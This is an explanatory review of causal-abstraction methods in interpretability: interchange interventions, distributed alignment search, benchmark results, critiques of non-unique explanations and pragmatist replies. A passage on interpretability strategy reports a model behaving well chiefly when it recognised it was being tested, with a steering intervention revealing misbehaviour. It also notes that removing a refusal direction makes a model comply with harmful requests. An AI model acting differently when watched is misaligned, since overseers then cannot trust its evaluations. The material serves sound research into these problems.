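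One correct prediction is weak evidence. If $L$ encoded $y + z$, the same swap would give $1 + 5 + 6$, which is also 12. Changing the source to $(4, 5, 9)$ separates the two hypotheses, because the output would still be 12 if $L$ encoded $x + y$ but 15 if it encoded $y + z$. Over all million pairs, a location that encodes $y + z$, or one that has no effect on the output, would match the predictions for $x + y$ only 6.7% of the time. A location that encodes only $x$, or the total of all three digits, would match them 10% of the time.

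But a network would also pass every test if $L$ stored $x$ and $y$ separately and later layers added them. Swapping $L$ would replace both digits, so the output would always match the prediction based on the partial sum. The theory allows this because $\tau$ may translate many different activation values into the same high-level value, and the stored pairs $(4, 5)$ and $(3, 6)$ can both translate to 9. To learn whether the network has already done the addition at $L$, a researcher needs a further test, such as looking for a part of $L$ that carries $x$ alone. If swapping this part gives $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$, the digits are still separate.

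### Distributed alignment search

The 2021 study swapped whole vectors of activations. This doesn't work if two variables share the same neurons, a problem that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes whether two inputs are both true. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, its two hidden activations are

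$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8.

Suppose we guess that $h_1$ encodes the first input. Let the base be $(0, 1)$ and the source $(1, 1)$. Replacing the base's first input with the source's should make both inputs true. But $h_1 = 0.60$ from the source and $h_2 = 0.94$ from the base add up to only 1.54, so the network outputs "false". This is the only one of the 16 possible pairs that fails, so the wrong alignment scores 94%.

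In rotated coordinates, the first coordinate, $0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2$, equals $x_1$ up to rounding, and the second, $-0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2$, equals $x_2$. If we swap only the first coordinate and rotate back, the activations become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". All 16 pairs now pass with this kind of swap.

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically:

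1. Choose a layer, a position in the text, and the number of dimensions $k$ that the variable may occupy. Start from a random rotation, and let the rows of a matrix $Q$ be its first $k$ directions.
2. Draw a base and a source, and use the high-level model to work out the answer $y^*$ that the swap should produce.
3. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$. Replace the part of $h_b$ that lies in the chosen subspace with the corresponding part of $h_s$.
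4. Let the base run continue from the edited activations, and measure how much probability the network gives to $y^*$.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to raise that probability, and repeat with new pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The swap in step 3 is

$$h' = h_b + Q^{\top}Q\,(h_s - h_b),$$

and the training loss over $n$ pairs is

$$\ell(Q) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(y_i^* \mid h'_i\big),$$

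where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to an answer after the edit. To align two variables at once, the method gives each its own subspace, at right angles to the other.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer is $y^*$. It is less strict than the equation for causal abstraction because it compares only the outputs and averages over pairs. Since the rotation is trained to make swaps succeed, accuracy is most informative on held-out pairs.

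### The early studies

The first large test, in 2021, used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The sentences combined quantifiers, negation and modifiers, and the high-level models computed the relation between two matching phrases before combining it with the rest. Geiger and colleagues compared the language model BERT, which labelled 88.5% of the test sentences correctly, with an older kind of network that labelled 46.3% correctly. For each network, they took 1,000 examples that it got right and tried swaps between all of them. They looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap worked in both directions and at least one swap changed the answer. For almost all the phrase relations, BERT's groups were sizeable and much larger than the other network's.

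In the same study, probes (small classifiers trained to read a variable off the activations) found the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps succeeded at only a few. Because information can be present at a location without the network using it there, this difference is a good reason to prefer swaps to probes.

With distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues obtained perfect scores on two tasks. The first was hierarchical equality, in which a network takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. A high-level model with one variable for each pair's equality reached 100% at the first layer. When each variable had to occupy its own neurons, the best alignment from an exhaustive search scored 60%. A rival model that stored the identity of the first object scored about 50%, or chance.

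They then ran the further test that the digits example called for, checking whether the subspace for the first pair's equality encoded the first object's identity. Accuracy on those swaps also stayed at chance, which suggests that the network had computed the equality by that point.

The result was different in the second task, where a version of BERT judged pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", with or without a negation. A high-level model with one variable for the negation and one for whether the first word implies the second scored 100%. But Geiger and colleagues could identify a single word with up to 98% accuracy from the subspace for the relation between the words, so BERT was apparently still storing the two words separately. A rival model whose only variable was the identity of the first sentence's word reached 96%, so the perfect score gave little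 reason to prefer the first model. Geiger and colleagues measured all these accuracies on the pairs they used to train the rotation, so they are weaker evidence than later results on held-out pairs.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took the method to Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given prices, which it did correctly 85% of the time. Their version of the search also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. They tested four high-level models, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

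| Variables in the high-level model | Best interchange intervention accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| The interval itself | 72% | about 60% |

How the four models' scores compare matters more than any single score. The models always give the same answers to unedited questions, so ordinary testing could not have favoured one over another, but swapping activations favoured the two with yes-or-no comparisons.

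Wu and colleagues also tested whether the alignments still worked in new conditions. A rotation trained with the limits \$5.49 and \$8.49 scored 94% with those limits and 95% with \$2.51 and \$5.51. Other alignments scored 83% when the researchers put irrelevant text before the question, and 83% when they replaced "yes" and "no" with "True" and "False".

### The 2025 benchmark

These studies each chose their own tasks and inputs, so their scores were hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a shared benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), with fixed pairs of inputs and a hidden test set. One of its two tracks tests methods for locating causal variables.

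Its multiple-choice task shows how specific a prediction can be. The high-level model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question has choices A, B, C and D, with the right answer fourth, and the source question has choices K, P, T and W, with the right answer second. Swapping in the source's position variable should make the network answer B, and swapping in the source's letter variable should make it answer P. B is not the right answer to either question, so the network can't produce it by repeating one of its original answers.

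The following scores are averages over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Whole vector" means swapping all the activations at the chosen location.

| Task and variable | Network | Distributed alignment search | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiple choice: position of the answer | Llama-3.1 8B | 77% (91%) | 46% (68%) |
| School science questions: position of the answer | Llama-3.1 8B | 74% (84%) | 47% (72%) |
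| Facts about cities: continent | Llama-3.1 8B | 75% (83%) | 53% (62%) |
| Facts about cities: country | Llama-3.1 8B | 58% (64%) | 47% (53%) |
| Two-digit addition: the carried one | Llama-3.1 8B | 54% (65%) | 35% (45%) |
| Two-digit addition: the carried one | Gemma-2 2B | 31% (35%) | 29% (35%) |

The addition results show that the search doesn't confirm every hypothesis it is given. In the high-level model, a variable records whether adding the last digits carries a one. If the base is $17 + 25$ and the source is $30 + 47$, the swap removes the carry and the answer should change from 42 to 32. The search did no better than chance with Gemma and found only faint signs of the variable with Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these networks may have no such variable, or may encode it in a way that a rotation cannot isolate.

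Mueller and colleagues also used the benchmark to test which part of the S-Inhibition Heads' output in GPT-2 small carries the position signal and which part carries the token signal. When each signal had to occupy whole heads, the best division assigned position to three heads and token to the fourth. Searching for directions within the heads worked better, reducing the mean squared error in predicting the logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for token. The typical error was still about 1.5 logits, compared with a total change of 6.7 when Wang and colleagues patched all four heads, so the separation is far from complete.

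Distributed alignment search had the advantage of training on the high-level model's predictions. Sparse autoencoder features, which researchers find without a high-level model, were no better than individual neurons for locating these variables.

Later in 2025, one team improved on some of these scores in a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding nonlinear functions to the search raised the average for the country variable in Llama from 58% to 70%. For the carried 1, the only new method tested scored 53%, about the same as before. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough search can locate variables that the network doesn't have, and call for more controls.

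### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If a subspace encodes a variable that the network uses, it should be informative outside the experiments used to find it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by trying to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer wrongly.

Huang and colleagues' most successful method uses swaps. Suppose the network completes a new sentence with the first of the two names in it, which may be wrong. We transplant the position variable from that sentence into one that the network is known to complete correctly. If the network now picks the first name there too, the variable in the new sentence was probably correct. They repeat this with many correctly completed sentences and use the results to score the original answer. The method doesn't require the right answer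 to the new sentence or any examples of wrong answers.

They measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. They also changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the answer but made the network less accurate. When the names came from another language, the result was 0.997 for swaps and 0.767 for the network's own confidence. When the price question used lira instead of dollars, the figures were 0.856 and 0.631. Swaps gave the best predictions in eight of ten such settings.

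Swaps had less of an advantage on familiar inputs. A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers did better than swaps on the price question (0.955 against 0.907), and the network's confidence did slightly better than swaps on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

This is useful evidence because there would be no particular reason to expect a subspace that passed its swap tests by luck to reveal the network's mistakes in new conditions. Subspaces with higher interchange intervention accuracy also tended to predict correctness better, but the relationship disappeared near 100% accuracy, and some early layers had high accuracy but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues propose choosing between equally accurate subspaces by how well they predict correctness. The study gives weaker support to any particular high-level model. For MMLU, which covers subjects from law to algebra, their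 high-level model described little more than the multiple-choice format.

### What a high score supports

The argument for the programme is that each swap tests a prediction that could fail, and a wrong hypothesis is unlikely to survive many of these tests. How unlikely depends on the task. In the digits example, rival hypotheses that made different predictions matched the network's output at most 10% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, a location with no effect on the answer can score 50% or more, so a score of 70% is much weaker evidence than it would be in the digits example.

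Training the rotation complicates the argument, because the search may have forced the alignment to fit the predictions. For Alpaca, the rotation matrix alone had 16.8 million entries. Wu and colleagues therefore ran the same search on a network of the same design with random weights. Its accuracy reached at most 69%, barely above the 66% achieved by always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% in the tests with new prices, added text and different answer words. Geiger and colleagues found that the search also failed on small random networks, though its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for an alignment that holds on new inputs and clearly outperforms the random controls. These controls don't rule out every other explanation. For example, the subspace may work by activating a pathway the network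 normally leaves unused.

Researchers in this programme claim that a high-level model has passed tests it could have failed. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues treat any proposed division of a network into parts as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can refute. Their theory guarantees that several high-level models can pass, since leaving out a variable or merging some of its values can turn one correct abstraction into a coarser one. Of the two best models of Alpaca, for example, the first leaves out a comparison that the second includes. Wu and colleagues write that a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

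A low score is harder to interpret, because the network may lack the variable or may encode it in a form that the search cannot find. The method also cannot discover a variable that nobody has proposed.

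## The case that successful swaps leave the variables undetermined

Critics of interchange interventions argue that contradictory causal models can pass the same swaps, not only coarser and finer versions of one model. They also argue that a search with enough freedom can make almost any model pass.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough that they could enumerate its possible explanations. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and it has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

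They looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is deleted. For each circuit, they listed the ways to assign its neurons logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the neurons' activations. The network contained 85 circuits with an average of 536 consistent labellings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

That search involved no swaps. For the swap test, Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for sets of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 such placements, with some for each algorithm, even though they accepted only an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. In another network of the same size, they tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a fixed depth. Four passed, so the swaps eliminated most of the candidates but did not distinguish among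 those four.

One circuit in this other network shows how such ambiguity can arise. It has 24 consistent labellings. In half of them, one neuron in the first hidden layer computes NAND (true unless both inputs are true) and its neighbour computes NOR (true only if both inputs are false). In the other half, the two neurons trade roles. The difference lies in where the analyst puts the threshold between false and true:

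| Inputs | First neuron's activation | Label with threshold at −0.003 (NAND) | Label with threshold at 0.321 (NOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | Highest | True | True |
| One true | Middle | True | False |
| Both true | Lowest | False | False |

The activation falls as the number of true inputs rises, so it has roughly three levels, and a threshold can be placed in either gap between them. A three-valued variable for the number of true inputs would describe both neurons without conflict. Some of the thousands of explanations therefore exist only because Méloux and colleagues required every variable to be true or false.

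As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that used swaps. The circuit search was incomplete because Méloux and colleagues had to skip the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement that passed the swaps. But training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope that language models, which do many things with the same neurons, have fewer explanations too.

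Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They could not check whether the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, but if so, the whole network has at least 3,209.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement about variables, because Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible even if they only put the same algorithm in different places, and a network may store the same value twice. The swap test is also much weaker here than in the three-digit example, because two true-or-false inputs allow only 16 ordered pairs of base and source, compared with a million. Still, different algorithms passed all the swaps that these inputs allow, so more swaps of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

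### An alignment map that fits any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search assigns them to directions, and the theory of causal abstraction permits any invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Sutter and colleagues proved that with this much freedom, an alignment map exists between any network and any algorithm, and every swap succeeds under it. They need five assumptions:

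1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could put them in a list. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would make the network give each possible answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
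5. The network gives the right answer to every unedited input.

The network that adds three digits can illustrate the proof. Suppose we want to show that the location $L$ encodes $x + y$. We choose new coordinates for $L$ such that each coordinate identifies the whole input by itself. For the base $(1, 2, 3)$, every coordinate holds the number 123, and for the source $(4, 5, 9)$, every coordinate holds 459. We then declare that the first coordinate is the variable $x + y$ and swap it:

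$$(123, 123, \dots, 123) \;\to\; (459, 123, \dots, 123).$$

No unedited run produces this combination, because in an unedited run the coordinates all agree. We are therefore still free to choose which activations it corresponds to. We can identify both the source and the base from the combination, and so compute the high-level model's prediction, $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$. We then define the map to send the combination to some activations for which the network outputs 12.

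Someone who believes that $L$ encodes $y + z$ can do the same. That model predicts $1 + 5 + 9 = 15$, so its map converts the combination into activations for which the network outputs 15. This pair of inputs was enough to distinguish the two hypotheses when the location was fixed and the swaps were ordinary, but both hypotheses pass on all million pairs when the maps are unrestricted.

The assumptions guarantee that such a choice is possible. No two inputs share their activations, so each coordinate can identify the input. The inputs are countable, so unedited runs use only countably many activation vectors, which leaves uncountably many unused ones for each answer. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

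Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer (the usual kind of language model) satisfies the second assumption with probability 1 when its weights are random real numbers. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found that no two produced identical activations. The third assumption can fail because some language models can never rank certain tokens first, though this seems to be rare in practice. Computers also round numbers, which the proof does not account for.

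A more important limitation is that the map in the proof performs the algorithm's computation itself. It must calculate that $4 + 5 + 3$ is 12 before it can set the activations. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

To find out what one can learn in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network, whose output can be converted back into its input. They could vary the network's complexity by changing its size.

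The first experiments used the hierarchical equality task. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, as in the earlier work of Geiger and colleagues. With the nonlinear map, it was close to perfect in every layer. The third-layer result therefore depended on the map, and a researcher who used only rotations might conclude that the network no longer had the variables there. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy.

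For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a high-level model with a single variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest Pythia models learn the task, but nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy on all the sizes when the models' weights were still random. The 410-million-parameter model starts to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect accuracy throughout training.

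A network with random weights hasn't learned to identify indirect objects, so the alignment map must have learned it instead. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. They are the best evidence that a high score can reflect the search more than the network.

The exception was a high-level model of hierarchical equality that stores the identity of the first object. Its accuracy stayed at about 50%, which is chance, even with the nonlinear map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted them with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples its training accuracy stayed at or below 55%. They conclude that their map was too small to fit the complicated function that the proof describes. So the searches that people can actually run are much less permissive than the theorem, although they can still find variables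 in an untrained network.

### Linear maps, new inputs and simplicity

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. With a rotation, the base activations, the source activations and the chosen subspace determine where a swapped combination ends up. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not apply to linear maps. In the largest Pythia model they tested, linear maps approached perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the network's own performance, though they sometimes exceeded it.

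A linear search assumes that networks encode variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A rotation can isolate the whole plane that contains a circle, so these examples weaken the assumption less than they seem to. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one step at a time, are a harder case. Geiger and Potts, two leaders of the causal abstraction programme, helped to show that some of them store sequences nonlinearly, and a linear search can miss variables stored this way.

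Requiring the maps to be linear also doesn't ensure that only one hypothesis passes, although it does rule some out. Méloux and colleagues swapped individual neurons, which is more restrictive than swapping along arbitrary directions, and several algorithms still passed.

Another reply is to require that an alignment work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. Their perfect scores came from test sentences that were new but could reuse names from training. A random split into training and test data is therefore not enough, and the test inputs should differ systematically from the training inputs. The alignment that Wu and colleagues trained on a random network also failed under new conditions.

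Requiring generalisation addresses the problem of overfitted maps well, but it doesn't help with the XOR networks, because the swaps there already covered every combination of true and false and left no new cases to test. For a language model, this requirement will rule out more hypotheses as the range of inputs grows, but nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

Penalising complex maps also seems natural, but it requires deciding how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. As the Pythia model trained, simpler and simpler maps sufficed, which suggests that training had made the variable easier to read. One could plot accuracy against complexity for a trained network and a random one and compare the curves, but this wouldn't settle how to weigh the two. Researchers had the same argument about probes. They proposed tests with random labels, accuracy–complexity curves and measures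 of description length, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never agreed on a solution. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the Pythia results but admit that they can't justify this formally.

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation for the XOR networks. They doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different algorithm.

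### What a claim about a mechanism has to specify

The position paper that Joshi and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, turns these problems into a requirement for anyone who makes a causal claim about a network. The claim should state three things: the exact quantity that the researcher wants to know, the class of interventions that bears on it, and the equivalence class that the evidence leaves open. (The usual term for the quantity is "estimand".)

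The patching experiment on the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small overwrites the outputs of four heads with values from altered sentences and measures the average change in the logit difference between the two names. This measurement cannot distinguish the position and token signals from any other pair of internal quantities that would respond to those sentences and affect the output in the same way.

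Joshi and colleagues say that a successful patch on a set of components $S$ establishes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde h_S), x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $h_S$ is the components' normal activation, $\tilde h_S$ is its replacement, and $do$ marks an intervention. In words, overwriting $S$ changes the output on average over the tested prompts. This does not show that $S$ is "the" mechanism, since other components might have the same effect. Nor does the average describe every prompt. If a patch raised the probability of "Mary" by 0.3 on half the prompts and lowered it by 0.3 on the rest, the two averages would be equal although the patch mattered every time.

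They don't require every study to find unique variables. If the aim is to separate harmful requests from harmless ones with a linear classifier, any invertible linear remixing of the variables will work just as well. Steering a model towards a concept may require identifying only the right group of related variables, whereas editing a single fact requires identifying each variable separately. This is a sensible use of equivalence classes, and it makes the dispute over uniqueness less absolute.

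### Do published claims go too far?

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often interpretability papers claim more than they show. They used Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its lowest rung is association (do $A$ and $B$ go together?), the next is intervention (does changing $A$ change $B$?), and the highest is the counterfactual (in this particular case, would $B$ have been different if $A$ had been?). Evidence from one rung does not in general support a claim on a higher one.

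They took 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned a rung to the method behind each claim and a rung to its wording. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than the method. In a typical case, the method was a patching experiment, which they put on the intervention rung, and the wording was "the circuit", which they read as a claim of uniqueness and put on the counterfactual rung.

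This survey is a weak basis for any precise figure. Joshi and colleagues did not sample the papers systematically. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations with human oversight, and seven models then repeated the classification. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 on the method's rung and 0.56 on the claim's rung. The second figure was below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Agreement on the annotators' confidence in their judgments was only 0.11. The share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model, and was 42% when Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt.

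The result depends just as much on the classification rules. Annotators ignored hedges such as "may encode" when they assigned a rung. If "the circuit" and similar conventional phrases do not count as overstatements, the share drops to 47%. The codebook puts "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer to authors puts it on the lowest rung. A probing study that uses "encodes" therefore overstates its evidence by two rungs under the codebook and not at all under the checklist. Joshi and colleagues present the survey as a pilot study of wording and caution against reading it as evidence that the findings are unreliable. It does support the conclusion that researchers often use words that readers could take too strongly.

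In May 2026, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu published *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, an audit of whether papers state the assumptions under which their evidence would identify a mechanism. For distributed alignment search, one such assumption is that the optimiser has found an alignment that was already in the network. High interchange intervention accuracy doesn't establish this, as the results from the random Pythia models show.

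One coder first reviewed ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Eight relied at least partly on a performance measure where they should have stated these assumptions. The other two were written mainly to criticise existing methods.

Two coders then classified 30 papers, and between 19 and 26 of these relied on a performance measure in this way, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements. Lin and Liu emphasise that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not normally show whether a paper has such a section. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was also low (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance). The ten papers that the first coder examined in more detail are better evidence, although Lin and Liu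 chose them deliberately and do not claim they are representative.

Their recommendation doesn't depend on the counts. They ask authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. They acknowledge that authors could technically comply by adding a section of boilerplate.

### Is a swap a counterfactual?

Joshi and colleagues hold that patching generally provides evidence about interventions but not counterfactuals. Suppose, for example, that in a drug trial, half the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may have no effect, or half of all patients may recover only with it and the other half only without it. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case but not in the second, and the trial cannot show which case is true.

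Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions has three steps. Abduction infers the unrecorded factors in the particular case from what happened. Action changes the variable of interest. Prediction then works out the consequences while holding the unrecorded factors fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, standard patching performs only the action and lacks the structural model that the other steps require. In their example, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have output if layer 5 had held the activations from "The Colosseum is in".

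The opposing argument is that a network has no noise terms to infer. Abduction then amounts to keeping the same input, and prediction amounts to running the remaining layers. The patched output is exactly what the network would have produced if the activation had taken the patched value. If a program picks the next word at random, a researcher can reuse the same random numbers. Unlike a doctor treating a patient, the researcher can always repeat the run under identical conditions.

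For activations, this argument seems right. Joshi and colleagues say that a component is necessary on a particular input $x_0$ if

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0),$$

that is, if setting the component to zero would have changed the output. Two runs of the network are enough to check this. Their own texts are not consistent on the matter, since the codebook puts interchange interventions on the intervention rung and the checklist for authors calls them counterfactual. They also list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

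The argument does not extend automatically to the variables in a high-level model. In the digits example, we might ask what the network would have answered to $(1, 2, 3)$ if the variable at $L$ had come from $(4, 5, 9)$. The answer is 12 under one unrestricted map and 15 under the other. Both are true counterfactuals about particular edits to the activations, but they give different results for the variable because the two maps define it differently. Moving to a higher rung of the ladder would not resolve this difference.

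Unrecorded factors can also return at the higher level. Even the best high-level models of Alpaca mispredicted some swaps, so something they left out must have affected those answers. To say what would have happened on one of those prompts if only the price comparison had changed, a researcher would first have to identify the missing factor, a step Pearl calls abduction.

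## The case that a unique set of variables is not needed

Méloux and colleagues show that several explanations can pass the same tests, then ask whether this matters. People who can predict and control a network using one explanation may not care that a rival would work equally well. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results.

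The analogy is imperfect because the two formulations predict the same result for every experiment, whereas two explanations of a network may predict the same results for every swap tried so far and different results for the next one. How much this matters depends on what people want to do with the explanation.

### Success on tasks that matter

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this view its research strategy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now picks a long-term goal, then a proxy task on today's models where success would be real evidence of progress towards that goal.

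Their main example is Anthropic's testing of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers derived a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and they didn't need to show that their vector was the only way to describe its awareness of being tested.

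The team's own work on sparse autoencoders had been less rewarding. For much of 2024 they measured progress by how accurately a few active features could reconstruct the activations, but they found it hard to say what a better score meant. They learned more by trying the features on tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built from sparse features to handle unfamiliar inputs better, and this mostly turned out to be false.

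A proxy task can also test understanding. If a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply with them. Interchange interventions are tests of this kind too, since each swap tests a prediction. A pragmatist can accept all the evidence from the causal abstraction programme without concluding that the high-level variables are the network's own internal variables.

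But a pragmatist may still have to choose between explanations. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues note that the steering vector for Sonnet might have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened, but either explanation would account for the rise to 8%, and the original test results were misleading only if the subtraction revealed the behaviour. Researchers could check by subtracting the vector in situations that the model does not take for tests. If misbehaviour increases there as well, the subtraction is probably causing it.

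### Who chooses the variables

*Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that causal inference can't be used to determine whether its variables are the right ones, because somebody has to define them first. In an example the post takes from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until we specify how people's weight would change, because losing weight through exercise has different consequences from losing it through illness.

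The claim "This attention head makes the model truthful" has the same problem. Researchers must first decide what counts as truthful, and different definitions lead to different causal questions. Similarly, "helpfulness" and "helpfulness that does not increase the provider's legal liability" are different variables. For a model that reasons in writing, researchers must also choose a word, a sentence or a whole step of the argument as the unit of analysis.

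The post proposes making these choices reproducible. Researchers would describe each variable in ordinary language, have a language model judge whether a text has the property, and check the judgments by hand. Anyone who disagreed could inspect a hundred examples and propose a better description. According to the post, publishing this labelling procedure is more important than publishing the code.

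This proposal makes clear what a variable means, but it doesn't provide an alignment map. Two researchers may agree on which sentences have a given position signal and still disagree about which part of the activations encodes it.

The post also claims that the only way to assess a causal model is to check whether it matches our subjective expectations, which seems too strong. People chose to look for a carried 1 in Gemma-2 2B, but their expectations did not cause the search to fail.

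Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, separate the analyst's choices from the facts more carefully. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead fish.) An analyst chooses which questions to ask about the network, which explanations to consider and how to measure error. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is then

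$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(N), S_e(q))\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $q(N)$ is the correct answer for the network $N$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives, and $D$ measures the difference. For swaps scored as right or wrong, $1 - L_\mu(e)$ is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The network does not determine these choices, but once an analyst has made them, the lowest achievable error and the explanations that achieve it are matters of fact. If several explanations tie, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them as an equivalence class, since picking one would be arbitrary.

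### The equivalence class as the finding

One can also treat the equivalence class itself as the discovery. Joshi and colleagues connect this idea to structuralism, the philosophical view that science describes relations and what stays the same under transformations, while the nature of the underlying things may remain unknown. On this reading, latent variables are coordinates for a structure, much as Cartesian and polar coordinates both describe the same plane and neither is the plane's true coordinate system.

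A statement about a network is therefore supported if it is true of every member of the equivalence class. For example, experiments may locate a two-dimensional subspace that holds the position and token signals but fail to separate the two signals. We can still say that the subspace affects the answer, that it has two dimensions, and what happens when we move the activations from one given point in it to another.

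The class also depends on which experiments are possible. Joshi and colleagues call this kind of identifiability "interaction-relative" and give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, no analysis of those texts can determine whether a network represents the two separately.

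A claim about variables is therefore provisional until someone specifies which interactions it covers. A new kind of edit may split the class, just as the magnet separated the filings. Structuralists can still want better experiments without needing a unique set of variables.

### What different uses require

For classifying, steering and editing, Joshi and colleagues propose how much ambiguity each use can tolerate:

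| Use | Largest acceptable ambiguity | What may stay mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying inputs into two groups | Affine | Any of the variables, by an invertible linear map and a shift |
| Steering behaviour | Blockwise | Variables that belong to the same concept |
| Editing knowledge | Elementwise | Nothing, though each variable's scale may be unknown |

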